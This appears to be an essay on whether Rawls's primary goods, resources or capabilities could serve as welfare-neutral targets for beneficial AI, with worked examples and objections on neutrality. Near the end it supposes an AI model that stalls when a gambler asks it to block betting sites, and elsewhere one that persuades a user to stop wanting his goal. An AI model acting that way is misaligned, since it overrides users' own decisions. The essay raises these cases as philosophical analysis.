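# Primary goods, resources and capabilities as welfare-neutral targets for beneficial AI

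## Why an AI might need a target that does not depend on a theory of well-being

To judge whether one person is worse off than another, political philosophers must decide what to compare. Well-being, or how well a life goes for the person living it, is an obvious candidate, but people disagree deeply about what it consists in. From the 1970s on, several philosophers proposed comparing the money, rights and opportunities that people have, or what they are in a position to do. The best-known proposals are John Rawls's primary goods, Ronald Dworkin's resources, and the capabilities of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum. All began as standards for judging societies. Developers of artificial intelligence now have a related problem, because anyone who builds a system to benefit people needs some account of what a benefit is.

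Suppose a man of forty on a modest salary asks an AI assistant to rework his budget so that he can drop to half-time and finish a history of his home town, which he has worked on in the evenings for years. The plan means a cold flat, cheap food and fewer trips to see his friends. He expects to be miserable much of the time and to have few readers, but he wants to write the book more than he wants anything else. Should the assistant draw up the budget or argue with him?

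Hedonists hold that a person's well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain in their life. An assistant with a hedonist's goal would try to talk the man out of his plan, unless the satisfaction of finishing seemed likely to outweigh years of misery. Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want, so the assistant should draw up the budget, perhaps after checking that he understands what living on half-time pay will be like. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, commonly including knowledge, friendship and health, are good for people whether or not they want them. The book would bring the man knowledge and achievement but leave him with worse health and less company, so the advice would depend on which goods are on the list and how much weight each one has.

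In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) set out the same three families of theories of well-being for the designers of assistants, but did not choose between them. They were thinking of cases where a user's wishes may conflict with his long-term health, and someone has to decide which part of his well-being comes first.

Each family of theories of well-being faces objections, and T. M. Scanlon's *The Status of Well-Being* (1996) collects several. Against hedonism, Scanlon describes a man who is happy only because he does not know that his devoted friends are artful deceivers. His life feels the same as one with true friends, yet it seems worse for him. Against the simplest desire theory, Scanlon imagines someone who wants a distant star to have a certain chemical composition. It would be odd if her life went better because the star had that composition.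 Counting only well-informed desires does not remove the difficulty, because a person can have a well-informed desire that a stranger she admires succeed. On objective lists, Gabriel and colleagues ask who gets to write the list and whether those people may override someone who disagrees with it.

A developer who tries to benefit people by having an assistant do whatever users prefer is still relying on a theory of well-being, in this case a crude desire theory. The assistant may have access only to the preferences that people reveal in their behaviour. Gabriel and colleagues warn that serving those preferences can mean serving short-term wishes at the expense of long-term well-being, particularly where a company earns money from immediate gratification.

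Choosing a theory of well-being is harder to defend when the choice affects many people. An assistant with millions of users would apply a mistaken theory to all of them, including those who reject it on religious or philosophical grounds, whereas a human adviser with the same theory would mislead only a few clients. Gabriel and colleagues expect the question "Who gave you the right to decide?" to recur.

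Some kinds of help seem to avoid that question. The assistant could find the man a cheaper heating tariff or a small grant for local historians, and the extra money would be useful to him on any of the three theories. Rawls called such things all-purpose means, and they are an appealing target. But they may not settle how the assistant should respond to the man's actual request, which was to move money he already has from food to the book.

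### Welfarism, metrics and rules

People who look for a theory of well-being often also assume that nothing but well-being matters when they compare two situations. In *Equality of What?*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1979) called this welfarism, the view that the goodness of a state of affairs depends entirely on the goodness of the utilities in it. By utility he meant pleasure or the fulfilment of desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses the term more broadly, for the view that well-being, on any theory of it, is the only value.

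A person can care a great deal about well-being and still reject welfarism. Sen takes up Rawls's argument about people who enjoy seeing others with less liberty than themselves. A welfarist has to give that enjoyment the same weight as equally intense enjoyment of food or work. Rawls thought the pleasure wrong in itself, but Sen points out that giving it even somewhat less weight is enough to reject welfarism. In another of Sen's examples, a woman can demand the same pay as the men beside her because she does the same job, without having to show that her life is going worse than theirs.

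Even a convinced welfarist has chosen only a metric, and an AI would also need a distributive rule. The metric is what one counts when comparing people's situations, and the rule determines how it should be spread among them. In one of Sen's cases, two people share a fixed income, and one of them, who has a disability, gets half as much utility as the other from any given sum. Suppose, for illustration, that the total is 100 and the second person's utility is the square root of his income. Maximizing total utility then gives the disabled person 20 and the other 80, because money produces more utility in the other's hands. Equalizing utility gives the disabled person 80 and the other 20, so the two rules reverse the shares even though both use the same metric. If the rule is still equality but the metric is income instead of utility, each person gets 50.

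Most of the dispute between primary goods, resources and capabilities is about what to measure. Sen says that his own proposal, capabilities, is compatible with different rules for distribution, such as equalising capabilities, giving priority to whoever has least, or directing help to wherever it adds most to the total. A developer who instructs an AI to "promote people's capabilities" has therefore chosen what to measure but not which of these rules to follow.

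### The monument

Two decades before his lecture on well-being, Scanlon (1975) asked in *Preference and urgency* what standard people use when they weigh one person's gains and losses against another's. He called a standard subjective if it rests solely on the preferences of the people concerned, and objective otherwise. His best-known example is a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Scanlon argued that although the monument matters more to this man than food does, it does not follow that he has as strong a claim on other people for help building it as he has for help getting enough to eat.

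The man in Scanlon's example may be right that building the monument is the best thing he could do with his life. The example concerns what others owe him, and Scanlon calls the strength of such a claim its urgency. Porter (2024) notes in *Enacted Appreciation and the Meta-Normative Structure of Urgency* that Scanlon uses "urgent" and "important" interchangeably, so the word should not suggest a deadline. If Scanlon is right, whether people owe someone help can depend on a standard other than how strongly he wants it, and a helper can apply that standard without first finding out which theory of well-being is true.

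Scanlon conceded that the reasons for using an objective standard "seem inconclusive and possibly circular". They might be circular if food counts as urgent only because people already believe they owe one another food, since urgency then cannot explain why they owe it. A defender of preferences will also object that if the monument matters most to the man, anyone who cares about him for his own sake should care about it most too, and that putting food first looks like paternalism. Sen sympathised with Scanlon but still found his categories "too pure", because one can consider both whether a person is hungry, cold or oppressed and what he enjoys and wants.

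The example is most persuasive when the helper is a stranger or a government. It is much weaker for a friend, who might well help with the construction.

### What a bicycle is good for

If the strength of a wish does not determine what people owe one another, the main alternatives are what people have and what they are able to do. A bicycle, for example, is a resource, a means that someone holds, like money or a bus pass. Some writers also count a person's health and talents as resources. Riding the bicycle to work is a functioning. Ingrid Robeyns (2014), in *Functionings and capabilities*, describes functionings as "beings" and "doings", and they include bad ones such as being undernourished. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning if one chooses to. A woman who owns a bicycle, knows how to ride and lives near a safe road has the capability to cycle to work even if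 she always takes the bus.

The resource becomes a capability only under certain conditions, which writers in this field call conversion factors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach*, these may be personal, sociopolitical or environmental. For the bicycle, they would include a sense of balance and two working knees, a custom that lets women ride in public, and the steepness of the hill. If a fit student in a flat city and a man with a damaged hip in a mountain village have identical bicycles, they have equal resources but very unequal capabilities. A person's capability set is all the combinations of functionings open to her. Combinations matter because she may be able to afford the bicycle or the winter coat but not both.

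Neither measure depends on how much anyone enjoys cycling or how badly they want to do it, so both look usable by people who disagree about well-being. But Scanlon observes that two lives can score the same on Rawls's measure or on Sen's even though one is much happier and more successful. On his reading, both men meant to measure only those parts of a life that basic social institutions have a responsibility to provide for.

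### Three jobs for an AI

An AI is not a basic social institution, or not usually, and whether the restriction suits it depends on the work it does.

Even when an AI serves a single user, Scanlon gives a reason to doubt that well-being matters most. He distinguishes a person's own decisions, the concern of a benefactor such as a parent or friend, and moral argument, and he denies that one notion of well-being plays the same role in all three. People deciding for themselves seldom think about their own well-being. Someone who campaigns to keep Venice from collapsing, for example, does it for the sake of Venice. A benefactor does have reason to ask what would be good for her friend, but she may also have reason to help him become a labour organiser even when that career will leave him worse off. An assistant could act as an extension of the user's own will or as his benefactor, and it would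 need to know what makes a life go well mainly in the second role.

One reply, found in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, is that a person who could achieve something significant by enduring several years' discomfort may sensibly ask whether the project is worth it for her own well-being, and that a helper who cannot fulfil all her duties of benevolence needs some way to weigh the benefits against one another. Our historian might want his assistant to help him answer the first person's question.

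Some AI systems divide resources among many people. Suppose a city has one fund for mobility, and an AI model ranks the applications for bicycles, wheelchairs and taxi fares. The fund can't cover every request, so the model needs a metric for comparing applicants and a rule for dividing the money. If it ranks by strength of desire, a keen amateur racer may rank above a man with a damaged hip. Equal grants would ignore his hip. Ranking by how well people can get around would account for it, but the model would need a lot of information about each applicant's body and street.

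The target may also need to be one the applicants could accept. Voorhoeve's *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* starts from the idea that justice in a pluralistic society requires a public standard of welfare. As far as is reasonable, this standard should include the things each person wants for herself and give them roughly the importance she does. It should also be sensitive to reasonable disagreement. It is not obvious that one standard can do both.

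Finally, an AI may help to shape institutions, for example by drafting a traffic code or advising a city on where to put cycle lanes. A new lane alters the conversion factors of everyone who lives along it, including people who never asked the AI for anything. Shaping institutions is the job closest to the one Rawls had in mind for primary goods. In practice the jobs overlap, since an assistant that helps individual users obtain scarce things also affects who else gets them. Gabriel and colleagues accordingly treat alignment as a relation between the AI, its user, its developer and society, and count it as a failure if the assistant disproportionately favours the user at society's expense.

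The question is whether primary goods, resources, capabilities or equal opportunity for welfare could serve as the goal of a beneficial AI, and in which of these jobs. The answer depends partly on how neutral these standards are, because a list of goods or capabilities may include an unintended view of the good life. It also depends on whether standards developed for arguments about what a society owes its members also suit an assistant whose user wants to eat less and write more.

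## Rawls's primary goods and how he justifies them

Rawls imagined a society with two groups. One valued beauty, gentleness and the care of nature. The other valued self-discipline and enjoyed risk and rivalry, and each group found the other's way of life distasteful. To say which group was doing better, a government would need a scale that both accepted, and Rawls thought there was none. But people in both groups needed money, legal rights and the freedom to live as they did, so he proposed that citizens compare their situations by such goods, which he called primary goods.

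The example comes from "Social Unity and Primary Goods", Rawls's contribution to Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). Rawls had introduced primary goods eleven years earlier, in *A Theory of Justice*, and the essay gives a revised argument for them. His list has five headings:

1. **The basic liberties**, among them freedom of thought and conscience, freedom of association, the political liberties and the protections of the rule of law. A member of a minority church has one of these goods if she may worship openly.
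2. **Freedom to move and to choose an occupation**, with a real variety of openings to choose from. A fisherman's son can leave the coast and train as a nurse.
3. **The powers and prerogatives of offices and positions of responsibility**, such as a magistrate's authority to decide cases.
4. **Income and wealth**, such as wages, savings and a pension.
5. **The social bases of self-respect**, meaning the features of institutions that normally support people's sense of their own worth. An equal right to vote is one.

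All five are features of institutions or of people's situation in relation to them. Rawls also recognised natural primary goods, such as health, vigour and intelligence, but he left them off the list because institutions influence them without directly controlling them.

### What the goods are for

Primary goods are Rawls's metric, and his two principles of justice are the rule for distributing them. Under the first principle, each person has an equal right to a scheme of basic liberties compatible with the same liberties for everyone else. The second principle allows social and economic inequalities only if they attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity and bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged members of society. Rawls called this last condition the difference principle. He applied both principles to the basic structure, which is a society's main institutions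 considered as one system.

Rawls's principles put equal liberties before economic gains, and fair opportunity before the difference principle. Rawls (1981), in *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, gives two examples. A government may not take the vote from a group to stop its members from blocking policies needed for economic growth. It also may not adopt a discriminatory military draft on the grounds that this would be the least disruptive way to raise an army. These limits hold even if the people who lose the liberty would also gain the money.

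Rawls held that a basic liberty can be limited only for the sake of another basic liberty. He distinguished limiting a liberty from regulating it. A chairman who makes people speak in turn, for example, regulates their speech but leaves them free to argue for any doctrine they like. Rawls kept the list of basic liberties short because a long one would bring back the balancing of interests that he hoped to avoid. The list includes a right to personal property, for example, but no right to own factories or natural resources. He required the priority of liberty only where a society's culture, institutions and economy make it practicable to exercise these liberties.

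Once liberties and opportunities are equal, citizens can differ only in the last three kinds of goods. Applying the difference principle to these requires identifying the least advantaged, whom Rawls defines as the people with the lowest index, or overall score, of primary goods over a complete life. A medical student who is poor now is not among them, because her lifetime prospects are good. The group consists by definition of people who are born into the lowest position and stay there, so a government cannot justify their position by pointing out that some poor children will rise. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999), Rawls offers two rough ways of identifying the group in practice. One could count everyone with about the income and wealth of an unskilled worker or less, or everyone with less than half the median.

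Combining several goods into one score is difficult, and Rawls mostly avoids the problem in the 1982 essay by using the principles in their "simplest form", which compares only income and wealth. Suppose a society with two groups of equal size can choose among three economic arrangements, all with equal liberties and fair opportunity. The figures are average yearly incomes over a lifetime.

| Arrangement | Worse-off group | Better-off group |
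|---|---|---|
| A | £30,000 | £30,000 |
| B | £36,000 | £80,000 |
| C | £33,000 | £120,000 |

The difference principle selects B because it gives the worse-off group the highest income. That group would get £3,000 a year less under C, which produces the most income in total, and £6,000 less under A, where everyone is equal. If a fourth arrangement raised the group's income to £40,000 but outlawed a religion, the first principle would exclude it whatever the incomes. Anyone applying the difference principle needs to know only which group is at the bottom and which arrangement is best for it, so they don't have to calculate whether the gains of the rich outweigh the losses of the poor.

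The simplest form leaves out goods such as positions of responsibility and the bases of self-respect. Rawls says that it presumably cannot settle the choice between a democracy with private property and democratic socialism, because that choice also involves these goods.

### What a rational person wants

In 1971 Rawls argued that these goods count as primary because a rational person wants them whatever else he wants. People have different plans of life, but with more liberty, opportunity and money they can generally expect more success in carrying them out.

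Rawls needed this claim for his main argument. In what he calls the original position, parties must agree on principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, talents, religion or conception of the good. This stops them from favouring themselves, but it also seems to leave them with no basis for choosing. Alasdair MacIntyre and Michael Sandel objected that nobody can choose ethical principles rationally without knowing their final ends or commitments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* replies on Rawls's behalf that people can judge the background conditions for pursuing their purposes without knowing what those purposes are. Almost everyone needs personal security, for instance. The parties are like a trustee who looks after a child's money without knowing what she will want to do with her life.

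The reply explains why the parties would want primary goods, but not why they would rank liberty above money. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made this criticism in 1973, and Rawls accepted that he had not sufficiently explained the ranking. If liberty and money are both just things that rational people want, a man who never votes might sensibly trade his vote for a doubled salary.

In the preface to the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls also listed the account of primary goods among the book's serious weaknesses. It had left unclear whether something counts as a primary good because of human psychology alone, or also because of a moral ideal of the person. He decided that it depends on the ideal too. In the 1982 essay, he argued against identifying primary goods by surveying what people in fact want, because there may be few ends that people generally share, and those few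 may be of no use to a theory of justice.

### What citizens need

By 1982 Rawls was defining primary goods as what people need as free and equal citizens who cooperate over a complete life. He attributes two moral powers to these citizens. One is the capacity for a sense of justice, which means being able to understand and apply fair terms of cooperation and normally wanting to act on them. The other is the capacity for a conception of the good, which means being able to form, revise and rationally pursue a view of what makes a life worthwhile.

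Citizens' "highest-order" interests are in developing and using these powers, and their interest in achieving their present aims ranks lower. The man writing the history of his home town has an interest in finishing it, but on Rawls's account he has a more basic interest in being able to decide that the book was a mistake and take up something else.

This gives Rawls a better answer to Hart. Someone who sold her liberty of conscience would give up part of what allows her to judge what the money is for. The answer is less obviously convincing for the man who never votes. Rawls allows that the political liberties may matter mainly because they protect the other liberties, and he thinks this is enough to give them priority.

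Rawls gives a separate reason for each kind of primary good. The basic liberties provide the conditions in which people can develop both moral powers. Liberty of conscience is the clearest case, because the parties do not know whether the people they represent belong to a majority or a minority faith. If they gambled on its being the majority, Rawls says, they would show that they did not know what a religious or moral conviction was. People also need the freedom to make mistakes in order to revise their views, and the freedom to associate with others who share them.

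Free movement and choice of occupation let people act when they change their aims. A priest who has lost his faith, for example, needs another way to earn a living. Offices and positions of responsibility give people scope to use their capacities for self-government and social life. *A Theory of Justice* gives a stronger reason, which is that people shut out of offices miss the self-realisation that comes from skilled and devoted work. Rawls calls this self-realisation one of the main forms of human good, which sounds very like an entry on an objective list of what makes a life go well.

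Rawls includes income and wealth because people can exchange them for what they need to pursue a wide range of ends. He made almost the same argument in 1971, and he probably still needs it. People need some money to develop and use their moral powers, but a modest sum might be enough for that, whereas under the difference principle the worst-off should have as much as possible. He includes the social bases of self-respect because he thinks citizens need a lively sense of their own worth to use their moral powers and pursue their aims with confidence.

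The new argument requires people to accept a moral ideal, whereas the old one seemed to require only that they be rational. Rawls calls his conception of the person liberal and denies that he ever intended the original position to be morally neutral. A woman who believes that the best life is one of obedience and that religious doubt is a temptation to resist, for example, may want money and security as much as anyone, but she has little reason to want institutions designed around her capacity to change her mind.

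Rawls would reply that he is describing her only as a citizen and offers no ideal for her private life. He says explicitly that people who take their beliefs on faith or from custom are not open to criticism for it. This reply helps, but she must still accept a public ranking of interests that she would not choose for herself. Rawls also argues that the ideal is already present in the traditions of modern democracies, but this argument has less force where those traditions are absent. The ideal may have been in Rawls's theory from the start, though. In an early review, *Rawls' Theory of Justice*, Scanlon described *A Theory of Justice* as presenting "a particular ideal of social life".

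It is also unclear what the argument offers people who lack the two powers. Rawls makes having them to a minimum degree both necessary and sufficient for full and equal citizenship. He assumes that everyone's physical and mental capacities fall within a normal range, and sets special medical needs aside for later. He had done the same in the book, where he argued that hard cases can distract our moral perception by arousing pity and anxiety. In 1982 he conceded that special needs would probably require a different or more comprehensive notion than primary goods, and suggested that Sen's capabilities might be a useful complement. A developer who used Rawls's list for an AI would also adopt his assumption of normal capacities, which would not hold for some of the system's users.

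### A standard open to public view

Rawls wanted citizens to be able to check whether their institutions were just. They can find out whether a country protects liberty of conscience by reading its laws and seeing how officials enforce them. Income is harder to measure, but in principle it is also a public matter. Neither check requires examining people's attitudes or finding out how happy they are.

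Rawls says that his difficulty with comparing people's happiness is moral and practical, rather than a doubt about whether we can know other people's minds. Even with a perfect instrument for measuring happiness, citizens with opposed conceptions of the good could disagree about whether institutions should try to increase it. They need a standard they can all accept, and strong feelings alone give no one a claim under it. In Scanlon's example, a man who wants to build a monument does not get a larger share because the monument means so much to him.

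The 1982 essay compares this standard with a formula that Rawls adapts from the economist Kenneth Arrow:

*w = u(x, y)*

Here *x* stands for a person's circumstances, including goods, rights and opportunities, and *y* for features of the person, including abilities, desires and aims. The result, *w*, is the person's overall well-being. Because everyone uses the same function *u*, citizens could rank all possible lives on one scale. Rawls replaces it with

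*g = f(xᵢ, p)*

where *g* is the index of primary goods, *xᵢ* is the set of primary goods that person *i* has, and *p* describes only what all citizens are assumed to have in common, such as the two moral powers. Since *p* is the same for everyone, differences in taste cannot affect the score. Rawls imagines one person who is satisfied with milk, bread and beans and another who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. If they have equal incomes, their well-being differs under Arrow's formula, but in the simplest form of Rawls's they come out equal. Whether that is fair to the second person depends on how far people are responsible for their tastes.

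Under Arrow's formula, we can raise someone's well-being by improving his circumstances or by changing what he wants. Rawls thought that citizens who all measured well-being this way would become "bare persons", ready to abandon their aims and loyalties whenever doing so promised them greater well-being. Arrow also disliked this implication and suspected that it denied people's individuality.

An AI with *w* as its goal would have the same two options. It could help the town's historian find the money for his book, or persuade him to stop wanting to write it. An AI with *g* as its goal would gain nothing directly by changing his desires, because *g* doesn't include them. This is a considerable advantage in a system that talks to people every day. But if the AI counted only his income and wealth, his score would fall when he went half-time, and the AI would have a reason to keep him working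 full-time. Rawls avoided this problem by comparing the prospects that institutions give people in different social positions, and letting people decide what to do with those prospects.

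## Whether primary goods are neutral between ways of life

Rawls imagines two groups, one that loves gentleness and one that loves rivalry. Both can use money and legal rights, but perhaps not equally well. Suppose everyone has the same income. The competitive people can buy racing cars. The gentle people want a quiet valley, which none of them can afford alone and which they lose if somebody builds a racetrack in it. The government has treated both groups alike, but the competitive group is much closer to the life it wants. Whether this makes primary goods biased depends on what neutrality means.

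### Aim, justification, effect and treatment

Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality*, distinguishes four ways in which a state might be neutral between conceptions of the good:

- **Neutrality of aim.** The state never adopts a policy in order to make a particular conception more or less successful.
- **Neutrality of justification.** The state's fundamental reason for a policy never includes a judgement about the value of a particular conception.
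- **Neutrality of effect.** The state's policies, taken together, do not make one conception more successful than its rivals, measured against some suitable baseline. Success can mean having more followers or being easier to live by.
- **Neutrality of treatment.** The state's policies give rival conceptions equal help or hindrance, whatever comes of it.

In one of Patten's examples, a local authority opens a field to any team that signs up. Many people want to play softball, but too few want to play cricket to make up a game. The authority has treated both sports equally, with very unequal effects. If it taxed the goods that one way of life needs at 15 per cent and those that a rival needs at 25 per cent, it would be treating the two ways of life unequally, even if it only wanted the revenue and nobody changed how they lived.

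Patten proposed neutrality of treatment because he thinks the usual tests of neutrality fail. A government might establish the majority church only because it expects this to make citizens more obedient, with no view on whether the religion is true. Its aim and justification would be neutral, but most people would say it was favouring a church. Neutrality of effect is too strict, because hardly any policy passes. Even the basic liberties make it harder for a dull way of life to keep followers it once prevented from leaving.

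In *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good*, Rawls (1988) claims neutrality of aim but gives up neutrality of effect as impracticable, because just institutions are bound to influence which ways of life last and gain followers. His justification is only partly neutral. He will not defend a principle by saying that Catholicism is true or that poetry is better than darts, but he admits that his defence of the list of primary goods rests on a liberal ideal of the citizen.

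Neutrality of treatment is probably the fairest test of Rawls's list of primary goods, though the term is not his. Patten thinks a state can help people without favouring anyone if it supplies what nearly every way of life uses. A fire brigade, for example, protects the synagogue along with everyone else's buildings. Primary goods seem similar, if nearly everyone does have a use for them.

In 1971 Rawls seemed to need primary goods to be useful in every way of life, not just nearly every one, because the parties behind the veil of ignorance try to get as many of these goods as they can. Kis (2002), in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that this is always rational only if nobody in ordinary life has an aim that conflicts with having more primary goods and outweighs it. He thinks some people do have such aims.

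Kis's condition may be stricter than Rawls needs. Rawls allowed that some people would turn out, for religious or other reasons, not to want more primary goods. Providing these goods can still be sensible, just as a trustee can sensibly save money for a child who may become a nun. But that doesn't make it neutral between ways of life, because people who turn out not to want more still have to live with the result.

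### The community and the socialist

Thomas Nagel raised the best-known objection in "Rawls on Justice" (1973). It has roughly these steps:

1. The parties choose principles for people whose conceptions of the good they do not know. Their choice is fair only if the goods they choose by are about equally useful for all those conceptions.
2. Primary goods come in individual shares, which people use to follow their own plans.
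3. Some people believe that nobody can live well except in a certain kind of society, such as one with particular economic relations, or one whose members work together to develop higher human capacities.
4. An individual share does little to bring such a society about.
5. So the parties' choice favours people whose plans need only their own share.

Patten quotes Nagel as concluding that Rawls assumes an individualistic view on which "the best that can be wished for is the unimpeded pursuit" of one's own path.

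It is hard to deny that such people exist. A man who thinks the good life requires a whole village to keep the Sabbath can close his own shop, but he can't live in a Sabbath-keeping village if half his neighbours keep theirs open. Rawls can more easily dispute the standard of fairness, because requiring primary goods to be equally useful for every way of life is close to requiring neutrality of effect, which he does not claim. Patten thinks a theory can avoid the objection altogether by deriving neutrality from some other value, such as a fair opportunity for people to live by their own conceptions of the good, because its foundations then need not be neutral.

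Adina Schwartz's "Moral Neutrality and Primary Goods", also from 1973, focuses on wealth. The parties prefer more wealth to less, so they choose institutions that suit people with that preference. One of them then discovers that she is a socialist who believes that people fulfil themselves in their work and that attachment to more than a modest amount of wealth gets in the way. She can refuse a pay rise, but she still has to live among neighbours preoccupied with theirs and work the hours that go with that preoccupation. The preference for more wealth, which Rawls thought rational for everyone, has made her worse off by her own standards.

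Piper points out in *Rawls's Instrumentalism* that both objections rely on what she calls the continuity thesis. They treat the parties as mature people who will later live in the society they chose and may regret their choice. But even if the parties are only a device for reasoning about justice and never live in that society, a real socialist asked to accept Rawls's principles as fair to her can still answer that they rest on a preference she does not share.

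### Rawls's reply to both

Rawls answered in "Fairness to Goodness" (1975) that the desire for more primary goods is attributed to the parties in the original position, not to actual citizens, who may care very little for money. He also defined wealth broadly, as legal command over exchangeable means of meeting human needs and interests. Groups can have wealth in this sense, and a commune needs it, in the form of fields for example, just as an individual does. Finally, he saw no reason why a just society should encourage people to live private lives. The basic liberties let people form communities and move between them, and he expected most citizens to belong to some.

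This is a good reply to Nagel about voluntary communities, but it doesn't help the man who needs the whole village. It is less successful against Schwartz. Suppose that in the earlier comparison of three economic arrangements, A, where everyone gets £30,000, also has the worker-run factories she wants, while B has ordinary firms and pays the worse-off group £36,000. The difference principle in its simplest form selects B, even if nobody in the society is greedy.

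Rawls could reply that positions of responsibility in the factories are primary goods too. But then someone must decide how to weigh them against £6,000 a year, and the socialist and a shopkeeper will give different answers.

Will Kymlicka defended Rawls in a 1989 article, arguing that the cost of a way of life should depend on what other people freely choose. If socialists can't persuade enough people to join them, they will struggle to find the resources for a commune, but nobody has wronged them. Kis replies that people may never have faced the choice between a communal society and a market one. Deciding whether to join a commune inside a market society is a different choice, because such a commune has drawbacks that a wholly communal society would not.

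Kis also describes how a market can replace a system of mutual aid that nobody meant to abandon. Households with a surplus usually give it to those who are short. One year some of them sell part of it instead, each treating this as an exception and expecting the others to go on giving. Too many do the same, and the households in need have to borrow. In later years they have debts to repay and so no surplus to give, and the gifts stop.

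The success of markets under free conditions does not show that those conditions were neutral. Even if they weren't, it doesn't follow that anyone treated the communalists unfairly. Their way of life depended on their neighbours continuing to share, and it is hard to see how they could have had a right to that without a right over their neighbours' lives. Kis thinks the communalists are mistaken, and objects only to using the markets' success as a reason to dismiss them.

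### Ends that may change

Allen Buchanan tried to show that any rational person has reason to want primary goods, whatever she now values. Rawls referred readers to his "Revisability and Rational Choice" (1975) in the essay for Sen and Williams. As Kis reconstructs it, the argument runs:

1. A person's conception of the good may be mistaken, just as a scientific theory may be.
2. It is therefore rational to stay open to revising it.
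3. Someone who is open to revision has reason to want the conditions for discovering mistakes, such as freedom of speech.
4. She also has reason to want means that would let her act on a new conception, whatever it turned out to be. Wealth is the obvious example.
5. So it is rational for her to want more primary goods rather than less.

Kis accepts that people should treat their convictions as fallible, but he doubts that the rest follows. He imagines an old-fashioned conservative who agrees that he might be wrong, but thinks that open public debate would destroy the tradition he lives by. He would grant freedom of thought to a few prudent people and censor everyone else. The conservative's case is not very convincing, because he must trust the censors to let through the argument that would prove him wrong.

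Kis's other example is harder to answer. An ascetic believes that in a world with so much misery, the only life worth living is one of working hard and giving away everything beyond bare subsistence. He admits he might become a hedonist in old age. But if he saves money for that possibility, he is already failing to live as he thinks he should.

Rawls's goods come from institutions, which removes part of the difficulty. The ascetic can give away every wage he earns and still be entitled to a pension at seventy. But he will not agree that a larger pension is better when the same taxes could feed somebody now. Buchanan's argument gives people a reason to want some reserve of liberty and money, but not to want as much as possible.

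It also works best for people who see a future change of mind as a possible discovery. Kis cites Derek Parfit's example of a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. The nobleman expects to grow conservative before he inherits, so he signs a document that will give the land away, which only his wife can revoke. He deliberately closes off an option, and it would be odd to call him irrational for doing so.

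### Refusing a larger share

Rawls wrote in 1971 that nobody compels people to accept a larger share of primary goods if they do not want it, and that greater liberty does a person no harm. *Harmful Options*, a post on the rationality forum LessWrong, sets out the intuition behind this, which is that someone who is doing X and gains a worse alternative can keep doing X. If that is right, primary goods can't hurt the people who have no use for them.

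A man who has twice lost his savings at roulette asks every casino in the county to bar him. When a new casino opens, he has one more option. In principle he can stay out, but he knows that late at night he probably won't. Rawls might treat compulsive gambling as a special case, like illness, since the parties in the original position choose for rational people. That is reasonable enough, but then his answer that people can decline options they don't want no longer covers everyone.

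A better reply is that barring himself is also an option, so a law that lets him do it gives him more choice. This is true on Monday morning, when he signs the form, but on Friday night he has less choice. He wants control over which options he keeps, and neither a higher income nor another casino provides that. An AI assistant that aimed to keep as many options as possible open to him each evening would have a reason to stall when he asked it to block the betting sites.

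The gambler suffers from weakness of will, but people with perfect self-control can also be worse off with more choice. Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald) argued this in *Is more choice better than less?* (1988), observing that choosing takes time and effort and that people become responsible for results they could have avoided. A daughter who has no say over which hospital treats her father can only hope he recovers. If she has to choose between two hospitals and he dies, she may blame herself for years. Declining to choose wouldn't free her from responsibility, because that would also be her decision.

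An option can also change how other people behave. A night cashier who can open the safe is in more danger than one who can't, since robbers have no reason to threaten someone who can't open it. Green (2012), in *Dworkin on choice*, his notes for a university class, mentions that control over information about oneself can be harmful. Suppose job applicants may decide whether an employer sees their medical records. The healthy ones will show theirs, and anyone who refuses will look ill. An applicant with a minor heart condition would be better off if nobody were allowed to show their records.

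Green explains a further objection Dworkin had to Rawls's remark about liberty. Rawls's principle gives everyone the same liberties, so a person may object to a liberty even if she never uses it. For example, someone who chooses not to pollute still breathes her neighbours' smoke.

Pollution is not much of a problem for Rawls, because his short list of basic liberties contains no right to pollute. But the list does include religious liberty, and a believer who thinks that heresy in the next street endangers his children's souls gains nothing from his own right to remain orthodox. He is in the same position as Schwartz's socialist, who could refuse her own pay rise but not everyone else's.

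Rawls's answer therefore holds only where people can quietly refuse a good and are unaffected by other people having it. A tax rebate that people can leave unclaimed is probably one such good.

### A monk, a farmer, a hedonist and a professional

Kis divides the question of neutrality into whether people have reason to want this list of goods, whatever their conception of the good, and whether they would all want the same mix. Four imaginary people give different answers.

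| Primary good | Monk | Communal farmer | Hedonist | Ambitious professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic liberties | Needs freedom to worship | Needs freedom of association | Wants personal liberty but never votes | Needs free speech and the rule of law |
| Movement and occupation | Needs it to enter his order, or to leave | Needs it to join, but it costs the farm members | Useful | Essential |
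| Offices and responsibility | Has promised not to seek them | Wants members to share them | Mostly a nuisance | A large part of the point of life |
| Income and wealth | Wants none himself, but the monastery needs a roof | Wants common land, not higher wages | Very useful | Useful, and a sign of success |
| Social bases of self-respect | Looks to God, but gains from equal citizenship | Looks to the other members | Gains from equal citizenship | Gains from equal citizenship and open careers |

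Everyone can use at least some primary goods. A monk, for example, cares intensely about religious liberty, because he can't live as a monk under a government that outlaws his order. More income does him no good but little harm, because he can give it to the monastery.

The hedonist wants nearly everything on the list but would rank money above his vote.

The farmer is worse placed, because these goods can work against him. Higher city wages make it harder to keep young people on the farm, and their freedom to leave is one of these goods. Those who stay may also change. According to *The Paradoxical Consequences of Choice*, a review of psychological research, thinking in terms of choice leads people to focus on themselves rather than on others.

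The professional gains from everything on the list, and one suspects that whoever drew it up had met him.

The list does not serve some people at all, such as a crusader whose faith requires him to suppress other religions. Rawls accepted this. He says in the 1982 essay that enabling everyone to advance their final ends, whatever these are, is neither possible nor desirable, since some people may want to oppress others as an end in itself. He thought it enough to make room for a wide range of worthwhile ways of life.

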